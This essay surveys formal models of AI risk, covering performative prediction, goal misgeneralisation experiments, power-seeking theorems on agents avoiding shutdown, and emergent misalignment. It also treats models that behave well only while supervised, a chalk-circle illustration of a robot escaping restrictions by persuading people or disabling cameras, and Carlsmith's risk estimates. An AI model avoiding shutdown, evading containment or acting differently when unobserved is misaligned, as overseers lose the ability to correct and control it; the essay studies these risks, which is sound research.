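A bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence the outcome they predict. Traffic forecasts are also performative, because drivers respond to them. When the bank retrains its model on new data, the new model changes the data again. This shift in the data depends on the model itself, unlike a shift with an outside cause such as a recession.

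In the formal version, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining finds the parameters that best fit the data produced by the previous model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit, while γ and β describe the loss function, which measures prediction errors. A high γ means that the loss curves steeply around its minimum, so the best model is sharply defined. If β is high, the slope of the loss can change quickly as the data or the model changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so if that factor is below 1, retraining leads to the same model from every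 starting point.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a bank's borrowers would default if it predicted no defaults, and that each percentage point it predicts adds ε points to the true rate. With squared errors, γ/β is 1, and the best new estimate is ε times the previous estimate, plus 1. If ε is 0.5 and the bank starts by predicting 0, its next estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If ε is 1.2, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on, passing 100 per cent at the seventeenth retraining. A default rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the assumption that each predicted point adds ε points must fail before then, just as the growth equation must fail before capability becomes infinite.

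Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge for any ε at or above γ/β. It can also fail for any ε above zero if the loss function lacks either the required curvature or smoothness. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise. With retraining, the model's predictions then alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

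*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest converges for a broader class of problems. Suppose a forecast is self-defeating, so that each new estimate is 1 minus 1.2 times the last. The estimates swing more and more widely. If the forecaster instead gives equal weight to the data from the last two rounds, they settle at about 0.45. This does not work for the bank with ε = 1.2, because its estimates keep moving in one direction. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks, since two networks with different parameters can make the same predictions.

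### Incentives to change the data

A stable model fits the data it produces, but a different model might have smaller errors on the data that *it* produces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast for heads is 75 per cent, which is also the true chance. The forecast with the smallest expected error is 83 per cent, although the true chance is then only 77 per cent. This higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Ordinary retraining ignores the forecast's effect on the coin and settles at 75 per cent, while a learner that accounted for that effect would choose 83 per cent.

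In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) study a system's incentives to change its data through its own predictions or behaviour. They call such a change an auto-induced distributional shift. Designers usually want the system to perform better without causing this shift, and its incentive to do so may stay hidden because the training method gives it no way to benefit. They warn that changing the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal the incentive.

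Suppose a news app has equal numbers of sports and politics readers, and predicts the clicks of sports readers correctly 90 per cent of the time and those of politics readers 60 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75 per cent. If it drives the politics readers away, its accuracy rises to 90 per cent although its predictions are no better. A system scored on each day's predictions separately gains nothing by annoying readers today so that they leave tomorrow, but one scored on a whole year's accuracy does, even if nobody wrote "drive readers away" into its goal. This is Goodhart's law with a feedback loop added, since the measure improves because the system has changed the population being measured. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating the whole subject as a new name for Goodhart's law. In the bank's case, for example, the interest rate alone can raise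 defaults, even if nobody is trying to game a measure.

Similar loops arise when language models help generate and select the data for their own further training. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats this as the same kind of feedback, because each update changes both the model's predictions and its future data. It also points out that uncertainty carries over from one round to the next, so an error in one round affects what the system learns later. For example, suppose 1 per cent of a model's texts contain some mannerism, and a filter is twice as likely to keep those texts as the others. If each new model reproduces the mix it was trained on, the share rises to about 2 per cent after one round and 91 per cent after ten.

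### Speed, stability and harm

Neither loop model contains a state that represents catastrophe. In the growth equation, a capability of a million could describe a system that cures diseases or one that kills people. Both models can be solved, but they lack most of what Kovarik and colleagues require for testing an argument about extinction, including people who could die and an environment that an agent could take apart.

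Stability does not guarantee a good result either. The bank with ε = 0.5 settles at a default rate of 2 per cent, twice what it would be if the bank's predictions had no effect. The mannerism spreads until every text contains it, and then the loop is stable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a loop in which a group's share of the training data shrinks with each round, in extreme cases until the group disappears from the data. A model of harm would have to rate how good or bad these end points are, which the convergence theorem does not do.

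Speed matters for harm mainly because people need time to notice a problem and respond. Ord warns that large jumps in capability from one release to the next would leave society no chance to learn from the harmful effects of intermediate systems. Combining the growth equation with a model that includes harm gives a rough idea of the effect. In the example of the hidden spike in a proxy, the expected value to people collapsed as the optimising power k rose from 300 to 500. If k equals A and c is again 0.5, that rise takes about 3.4 years when φ is 0.8, one year when φ is 1, and less than four months when φ is 1.2. Setting k equal to A is arbitrary, and all the harm comes from the spike, so if the proxy were exactly right, faster growth would only bring the benefits sooner.

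## What can be proved about behaviour in situations unlike training?

A feedback loop is only one way for a system to reach situations unlike those in its training. The world may change, or people may use the system for something its developers never tried. For the simplest kind of learning, which sorts inputs into two classes, a standard guarantee covers such cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that the error rate in new situations is at most the sum of three terms:

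- the error rate in situations like those in training
- a measure of how much the new situations differ from the old ones
- the lowest total error, over both sets of situations, that any single rule can achieve

Suppose an alarm should sound whenever a machine is hotter than 50 degrees, and a learning program can adjust only the temperature above which the alarm sounds. In training, all temperatures from 0 to 100 degrees are equally common, and the program sets this threshold at 52. The alarm is wrong between 50 and 52 degrees, so its error rate in training is 2 per cent.

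The second term is the largest gap, for any two rules the program could have chosen, between how often they disagree in the old situations and how often they disagree in the new ones. Alarms set at 0 and 10 degrees disagree on 10 per cent of the training temperatures. If the machine later runs at 10 to 110 degrees, they never disagree, so the gap is 10 percentage points, and no other pair has a larger one. The third term is zero here because an alarm set at 50 is right in both ranges. If a second machine ran at 0 to 100 degrees but needed its alarm at 80, the errors on the two machines would add up to at least 30 per cent for any single setting, and nobody could discover this from the first machine's data alone.

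| New temperatures | Difference term | Upper limit on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 to 110 | 10% | 12% | 2% |
| 50 to 150 | 50% | 52% | 2% |
| 100 to 200 | 100% | 102% | 0% |

In the last row, the bound permits any error rate. This alarm happens to do well there, but another might not. Suppose the correct setting is 100 degrees and the program settles on 200. The machine never exceeds 100 degrees in training, so the alarm set to 200 makes no training errors, but it stays silent at every dangerous temperature between 100 and 200. Both settings fit the training results perfectly, so no proof could rule out this outcome from those results alone.

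Ben-David and colleagues chose their measure of difference partly because people can estimate it without knowing the right answers in the new situations. They need only samples of the old and new inputs and a program that learns to tell them apart. Even for rules as simple as the alarm's, though, estimating the difference from 1,000 samples from each set adds about 55 percentage points to the bound at 95 per cent confidence, and using 100,000 still adds about 7. Developers cannot make this estimate for a situation that has never occurred, because they have no samples of it.

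The bound also assumes that the new situations don't depend on what the agent does, but an agent can bring them about. In the earlier hidden-spike example, random tests would almost never have found the flaw in the proxy, but a strong optimiser reached it nearly every time.

### Competent but wrong

An error rate counts all mistakes equally, but an agent can fail in a new situation in two different ways. It may lose its competence. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) reports that the performance of language-model agents often collapses when the rules of their environment change. Or the agent may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. This is potentially worse, because the agent's skills then help it reach bad outcomes that an incompetent agent would reach only by accident.

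Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They then made the end wall passable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

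In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training reward never distinguished colour from shape, so neither choice is a mistake by that standard.

Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralisation formally, by asking whether an agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or the output of a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, against 7 per cent for one that got stuck. The definition also requires the agent to earn a low reward, but it cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a catastrophic one because, as Marklund and colleagues point out, it does not define "low".

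### Training on the cases that matter

Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove theorems about how well this remedy works. In one of their examples, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. Only the few mazes with cheese elsewhere show whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or the corner.

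Suppose the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes, and the best possible score in any maze is 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then falls short of the best average score by at most 0.01. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and a procedure that stops within 0.01 of it may well produce this mouse. In a building where the cheese is never in the corner, the same mouse could score almost nothing. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it will.

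Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a different training objective removes the problem. The procedure finds the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and trains it on those. If this brings the worst average shortfall down to 0.01, the agent's average shortfall cannot exceed 0.01 on any mix of the mazes, however unlike the original mix. The guarantee holds whatever goal the agent would otherwise have learned, but it covers only mazes that the developers could have included and requires a correct reward in each.

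The experiments used three small environments. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless the revealing levels made up about 10 per cent of the total in two environments, or 1 per cent in the third. The most advanced version of the new method succeeded in all three even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. However, it was given the exact best score for every level, which the researchers could compute only because the levels were small enough to solve. When the method had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in an environment with keys and chests. The guarantee is therefore hardest to use where people cannot work out the best behaviour.

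### An off switch in an unfamiliar place

None of these experiments involves shutdown. Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue that an agent whose training does not fully determine its goal would probably avoid being switched off. They divide states into those the agent visits in training and those it does not. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. A goal is compatible with training if the agent's behaviour in every visited state is optimal for that goal. In CoinRun, for example, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both compatible with training.

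They then place the agent in an unvisited state where one of its actions shuts it down for good. Every state it can reach from there is also new. They reason that rearranging the rewards of these new states leaves the agent's training behaviour optimal, so the rearranged goal is still compatible. This step also requires a condition they don't list, which is that the agent could not have reached the new states during training. Otherwise, a large reward there might have made its actual behaviour a poor choice.

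The rest follows Turner and Tadepalli's swapping argument. It starts with a compatible goal that favours shutdown and swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can revisit forever. The agent can collect a reward only once in the shutdown state but repeatedly in the other, so after the swap it prefers to stay on if it cares enough about the future. If it reaches the other state on its third step and stays there, a discount factor above about 0.62 is enough. With n such states to swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown.

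To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramár need the assumption mentioned earlier, that training is equally likely to pick any compatible goal. They also assume that no reward is negative, and this affects the result more than the counting does. In the earlier example, the robot had rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for off, window and desk in some order. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot is one step from each. Even a reward of 1 adds up to 10 if the robot collects it for ever, while shutdown gives at most 3, so the robot avoids shutdown in all six arrangements, not just four. Now subtract 4 from every reward, so that they are −1, −2 and −3. Staying on then totals −10 at best and shutdown gives −3 at worst, so the robot switches itself off every time. Subtracting the same amount from every reward makes no difference when all runs are equally long, but here it reverses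 the result. The theorem therefore applies to agents that gain reward by staying on, and developers who gave a negative reward at every step would get the opposite tendency.

The assumption about random selection is the weaker of the two. If a goal is an arbitrary list of rewards, an agent's training is no evidence of which new states it will prefer. The agent in CoinRun would then have been as likely to run to a random ledge as to the right-hand end. It ran to the end nearly every time, because that goal shared a feature with its training. The experiments that show goal misgeneralisation are therefore also evidence against the assumption that goals are selected at random. Krakovna and Kramár call it a simplifying assumption and invite others to relax it.

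### Goals built from features

A more realistic model would attach value to features that old and new situations have in common. Brown and Young (2026) develop one in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* and test it on 298 agents. Each agent learned to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, and many then had a second stage of training with a different object. After training, the researchers had every agent choose between the objects in all 276 possible pairs, which included colours and shapes that no agent had pursued in training.

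The agents behaved predictably. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. They correctly predicted the more popular object about 90 per cent of the time. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents often still preferred the first goal's features after the second stage of training.

In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target, and each of its features gains value in proportion to the square of its salience, which measures how readily the network learns that feature. (The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another.) Suppose shape is twice as salient as colour, the target is 4 and every value starts at 0. The table shows the result of training first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

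| | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| After the second stage | 1.44 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 4.64 | 4.00 |

The second stage achieves its aim, since the agent now values the red ring at the full 4. But the agent never meets a cross during that stage, so nothing lowers the value of crosses, while red has become more valuable. If the agent later sees both objects, it will usually choose the old goal. A developer who tested it only on mazes with a single red ring would find nothing wrong.

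A version of the model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. This is better evidence than a close fit to data the model had already used. But all the agents had the same type of network and learned in simple mazes, each from a single random starting point. Not all agents prefer shape, either, since the one that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line preferred colour.

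### Does broad training solve the problem?

Thorstad replies to such experiments that broader training makes these errors less likely, so a system that has learned from text on nearly every subject is unlikely to make the mistakes of a simple game-playing agent. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed, it answered that hoarding keys would defeat the purpose of the game.

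The maze and coin experiments support him in part, since a modest number of revealing levels was often enough. They also show that variety alone does not help, because the CoinRun agent trained on many varied, automatically generated levels and still learned the wrong goal when the coin was always at the end. Broad training has to include situations where the intended goal and its rivals require different actions, and developers may not know what the rivals are.

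A sensible answer also does not guarantee sensible behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. This is far from pursuing keys for their own sake, but it is a slight form of the same error in a system with broad training.

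Emergent misalignment provides stronger evidence. Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models further on computer code with security flaws, and the models began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this affected 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with the explanation that it was for a security course. The models had already been trained on a broad range of human writing, yet further training on a narrow task changed their behaviour widely. The same paper finds that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects makes the misalignment worse, so broader training can also strengthen behaviour that nobody intended.

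One reply, which *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) attributes to Minder and colleagues, is that narrow data are an unrealistic substitute for full training and researchers should mix in harmless data. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, but it leaves open what happens if a small part of a large training set teaches the wrong thing.

Broad training could also fail if a system can tell training from use. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) speculates that a system with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and change once it noticed training was over. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built a language model with a crude version of this problem. They first taught it to imitate two characters. Alice answers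 quiz questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model adopted each character about half the time.

The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 per cent, but accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model could still answer the B questions, but training had selected Alice. In a larger version with six kinds of task, training on three made the model refuse the other three. Barzdukas and colleagues put these characters into the model on purpose, so the result does not show how often such a failure arises naturally, but it does show that rewarding good behaviour on more tasks need not improve behaviour on the rest.

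Thorstad also writes that no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to what the argument for catastrophe requires. Experiments with mazes, quizzes and chat answers cannot test that claim, because they give a system little opportunity to do serious harm.

### What selects the goal?

Many goals can fit the same training data, so predicting behaviour in new situations requires something besides the reward. Barzdukas and colleagues analyse a very simple case in which a system mixes several fixed policies and training changes only their shares. They prove that policies with less than the highest reward die out. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with a larger share keeps its lead, and its lead grows.

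Suppose two policies each earn a reward of 1 and start with shares of 50 and 25 per cent, while a third earns 0 and starts with the remaining 25. By the time the third has fallen to 1 per cent, the first has about 85 per cent and the second about 14. The first policy's share has gone from twice the second's to about six times, even though both earn the same reward. If the two differ only in situations outside training, the system's behaviour there depends mostly on the shares they started with.

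For a large language model, those starting shares depend on everything it learned earlier, and researchers have only begun to measure them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tests the idea that a lesson spreads further if the model learns it while acting like its usual self. In its experiments, researchers taught models to respond under a special prompt as they would by default, then trained new behaviours under that prompt. The new behaviours spread more widely in all nine conditions.

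These findings concern which lessons generalize, and they do not yet provide a theory for calculating, from a network and its training data, the probability of each goal compatible with that data. Such a theory could replace the random choice in Krakovna and Kramár's argument, and it might give useful answers where Ben-David and colleagues' bound permits any error rate. Brown and Young's model comes closest, but it has 57 adjustable numbers, which they set by observing similar agents in unfamiliar situations. Developers of a new, powerful system would need the prediction before they had any such observations.

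## What can be learned if no solvable model contains every mechanism?

None of the solvable models described so far combines a goal that is hard to specify, people who can die, an environment the agent can take apart and restrictions that can fail. If the conjecture of Kovarik and colleagues is right, nobody will find one that does. Researchers could still split the question into parts, prove theorems about complicated environments without solving them, or run experiments instead of proving theorems. Kovarik and colleagues allow for splitting the question, but they have independent parts in mind.

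### Parts that are harmless on their own

One of their illustrations shows why independence matters. A powerful robot answers hard questions well but also seeks power, so its owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone outside to carry out its instructions, build a helper from its own parts, damage its cameras so it can't see the chalk, or find an unforeseen way to manipulate people.

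Two teams could split the work of checking whether this arrangement is safe. One studies the robot's goals in a sealed room, where it cannot affect anything, and finds no harm even when the goal is terrible. The other studies the chalk circle, using a robot whose goals exactly match its owners', and finds that it sometimes crosses the line but does no harm. Both reports are accurate, but neither team tested a robot that has a terrible goal and can leave the circle, and that robot may be very dangerous.

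In the simplest formula with this property, harm is misspecification times reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If either factor is 0, harm is 0, but if both are 0.9, harm is 0.81. Small values also mislead, because a team that held reach at 0.1 would never see harm above 0.1, however bad the goal. If harm were instead the sum of the two factors, separate teams could each measure one factor's contribution and add the results.

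Multiplication is a strong assumption too. Sienicki and Sienicki object that if a risk is the product of many factors, a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. If access to outside tools is one of the factors, the formula gives zero risk for an AI system without it, even though people can still act on what the system tells them. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a smoother formula, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the sum of a constant, a term for each factor and a term for each pair of factors. They offer it only as an illustration and have not fitted it to any data. In the table, the constant is −6, each factor adds 2, and in the last column the pair adds another 4.

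| Bad goal | Reach | Product | Smooth score, no pair term | Smooth score, with pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Teams that vary one factor at a time see only the first three rows, where the last two columns are identical. They would have to combine the factors to learn whether the score is 0.12 or 0.88. Ten factors that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, so researchers need some reason to ignore most of them.

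Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on psychology and computing, offered such a reason in a 1962 essay on complexity. He observed that many complex systems are nearly separable, meaning that their parts interact weakly and slowly compared with what happens inside each part. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles, where the temperature evens out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. The whole building has no simple model, but simple models work for particular timescales. One can study each room separately over an hour, or ignore the cubicles and give each room a single temperature over several days.

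Some parts of the argument about AI probably pass this test. For example, a researcher studying which goals a training method produces can ignore how long it takes to build a chip factory. An agent's goal and the restrictions on the agent do not pass, because a capable agent chooses its actions in response to the restrictions, and the better it plans, the more closely the two are linked. A model of the chalk circle therefore needs at least a rough model of the robot's goal.

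### Adding up the premises

Splitting a verbal argument into premises raises the same difficulty, because the probability of each premise doesn't determine the probability that all of them are true. With three premises that are each 50 per cent likely, the probability that all three are true is 12.5 per cent if they are independent, 50 per cent if they are either all true or all false, and 0 if they can't all be true.

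The usual remedy is to estimate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiply. This rule is correct however the premises are related. If three premises are each 50 per cent likely, but are always either all true or all false, the estimates are 50, 100 and 100 per cent. The link can also be weaker. If alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each premise is 90 per cent likely if alignment is hard and 10 per cent likely if it is easy, then each premise is still 50 per cent likely on its own. But if the first is true, alignment is more likely to be hard, so the estimate for the second rises to 82 per cent and the estimate for the third to 89. If the premises are otherwise independent, the total is about 36 per cent, nearly three times the 12.5 per cent for fully independent premises.

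Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this rule to the argument that AI systems will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The argument is about systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. In the table, "misaligned" means that a system would seek power in unintended ways once in use.

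| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
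| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith calls these figures subjective and unstable. The total ranges from about 1 per cent with his lowest estimates to about 40 per cent with his highest, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He also notes that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises are false, so the total is a lower bound.

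The rule accounts for dependence between steps only if the person using it estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) doubts that people do this well. He argues that someone who tries to sound uncertain about each of n steps will drift towards a total of 1 in 2^n, whatever the argument is about. That is 1 in 64 for six steps and 1 in 8 for three. Soares expects that if the first few steps have happened, some underlying cause also makes the later ones likely, so the later estimates should be close to certainty. For a version of the argument with three premises, he gives 85, 95 and 95 per cent, or 77 per cent in total. He then got 69 per cent for the six-premise version, and suspects that the same bias affected him. Carlsmith's own three-premise version again comes to about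 5 per cent, but this is weak support for his original figure because Carlsmith had tried to keep his estimates consistent across the versions.

In his reply, Carlsmith argues that some claims do need many separate things to happen, such as the forecast that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. If a common cause links several premises, he would make that cause a premise. He accepts that the speed of AI progress or the general competence of society might be such a cause. But he sees little connection between how hard alignment is and when powerful systems will arrive.

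Soares also thinks that Carlsmith asks too little of the optimist. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, with probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, its probability is only 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith answers that people might survive without all three, but the same objection applies to his own six premises. According to the wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, he treats catastrophe as needing every condition on a list, while Soares treats it as having several possible causes, any of which would be enough. Three independent causes with a 20 per cent chance each give a total of 49 per cent, but if they always occur together, the total is 20 per cent. Treating events with a shared cause as independent therefore makes Carlsmith's total too low and the total for a list of separate dangers too high.

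A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the chance of catastrophe at 2.6 per cent. He gives a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he gives ordinary training a 70 per cent chance of making them safe. If ordinary training fails, he gives better methods a 70 per cent chance of working, and if those fail too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down. If they do not, he gives a 20 per cent chance that the systems are unable to defeat humanity. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the blogger takes an outside view of each step, although the later steps concern very unusual worlds. Someone who gave humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving each of the next hundred years, without thinking further about any of them, would arrive at a 63 per cent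 chance of doom.

The blogger says he did assume the earlier failures at each step, and that a lot of hope remains even after them. That is possible, but the second figure of 70 per cent looks high. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than people had hoped, so better methods are less likely to succeed. Lowering that estimate alone to 30 per cent raises the total to 6 per cent. The structure of the argument doesn't determine which figure is right.

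This limits what a formal model of one premise can contribute. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises and examines only some of those premises, which is a sensible division of work. But multiplying the premises' probabilities requires the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones hold, and a model that leaves out the earlier premises doesn't estimate that. For example, a model of how well people can restrain an AI system has to include a system that would be worth restraining.

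Studying only one part of the risk can also make progress look like a setback. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that humanity recovers from it. Suppose that 10 out of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and that humanity recovers in 8 of those 10. A safety measure that prevents 5 of the recoverable catastrophes and 1 of the permanent ones leaves 3 recoverable and 1 permanent. The risk of permanent loss has halved, but the recovery rate has fallen from 80 to 75 per cent, so a team that studied only recovery would advise against the measure.

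### Theorems that cover a whole class

Some facts can be proved about environments that nobody could solve. In a Markov decision process, giving an agent one more action never lowers the best score it can reach, because it can always ignore the action. This proof holds for any number of states, just as the argument about the extra stone in Hex holds for boards of any size. Many of the theorems in earlier sections also don't require solving the environment, including those of Turner and colleagues on power and of Marklund and colleagues on the information in a proxy.

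Such theorems offer a way around the conjecture. To use one, researchers would only have to show that the real world belongs to the class, which might mean checking just a few properties.

Checking even one property can be hard, and a result may fail just outside the class of models it covers. The theorem about extra actions assumes that nothing else in the environment changes when the agent gains an option, but other agents can react to that option. Suppose a company would rather pay a ransom of 10 than lose data worth 100. A thief can then profit by stealing the data and collecting the 10. If the company had no way to pay, the thief would have nothing to gain and would leave it alone, so being able to pay costs the company 10. An AI system might likewise end up worse off by acquiring a dangerous ability, if people noticed and shut it down. The theorem's assumption therefore fails in the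 real world, where agents react to each other. Such reactions are among the features that Kovarik and colleagues want in an informative model.

A general theorem also has to be true of the most harmless environment it covers. Nobody can prove that avoiding shutdown hurts people in every environment with an off switch, because some of those environments contain no people. Assumptions about people and what they depend on would allow a stronger conclusion, but with each one the theorem covers fewer environments and critics have more to dispute. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to theorems of this kind and traces them in two very different models: Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of separate regions, and the Markov decision processes of Turner and colleagues.

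No theorem described so far both clearly applies to the real world and reaches a conclusion about extinction. This doesn't refute the strategy, but nobody has yet proposed a general property that would settle the question.

### Simple models of complex systems

Researchers who study complex systems have a broader objection to simple models. They argue that the behaviour of a power grid, an economy or a large organisation depends on how its parts interact, so a model that leaves out most of the interactions will miss what matters. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Its legs probably shook as they unfolded, sensors registered the movement as a landing, and software switched off the engines while the spacecraft was still high above the ground. The legs, sensors and software had all worked as specified, so testing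 each one alone would not have revealed the problem.

The response to dangerous AI would involve companies, governments, users and many AI systems. Carlsmith writes that scenarios in which society struggles with increasingly serious failures are difficult to analyse in any detail because they involve so many actors and feedback loops. A model with one agent and one off switch leaves out almost all of them.

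The lander is a good reason to study how parts interact, and a simple model can include the interaction that matters. Sienicki and Sienicki cite simple mathematical models by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues of networks that depend on each other, such as electricity and communications. In these models, failures spread back and forth, and the linked networks are more fragile than either would be alone. Sienicki and Sienicki add that applying the result to a real country would take evidence about how its networks depend on each other.

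Ecology offers an older example of a simple model that worked. During the First World War there was much less fishing in the Adriatic Sea, and the share of sharks and other predators in the catch went up. At the port of Fiume it rose from about 12 per cent in 1914 to 36 per cent in 1918. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with two equations, in which x is the number of prey and y the number of predators:

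dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = −cy + dxy

Prey multiply at a rate a, predators die at a rate c, and the terms with xy represent predators eating prey. Over a full cycle, the average number of prey is c/d and the average number of predators is a/b. Fishing that removes a fraction e of both kinds per unit of time lowers a by e and raises c by e. The averages become (c + e)/d for prey and (a − e)/b for predators, so moderate fishing increases the average number of prey and reduces that of predators. With a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.5 and d = 0.01, the averages are 50 prey and 10 predators without fishing. If e is 0.2, they are 70 prey and 8 predators, and the share of predators falls from 17 to 10 per cent.

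Volterra left out the weather, the ages of the fish and every other species. His model would be useless for predicting next month's catch, but it led to a surprising general conclusion, that killing predators and prey at the same rate helps the prey. Californian citrus growers saw this effect in the 1940s. After they sprayed DDT, a scale insect that damages the trees became more common, because the spray had killed the beetles that ate it.

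In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that no manageable model of a complicated population can be general, realistic and precise at once. A model with every detail would have more quantities than anyone could measure, and equations that nobody could solve, so ecologists have to decide what to give up. Approaches to AI risk also differ in what they give up. A theorem about every Markov decision process sacrifices realism, while a test of one AI system in one setting sacrifices generality. Carlsmith's argument covers many possible futures in realistic terms, but it is imprecise, because the overall probability could be anywhere between 1 and 40 per cent.

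Levins proposed building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results on which they agree. Volterra's claim holds in many variants of his model. If a limited food supply also holds down the number of prey, for instance, fishing still raises the average number of prey and lowers that of predators. Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that agreement between models proves little if all of them are false, since they may share the same mistake.

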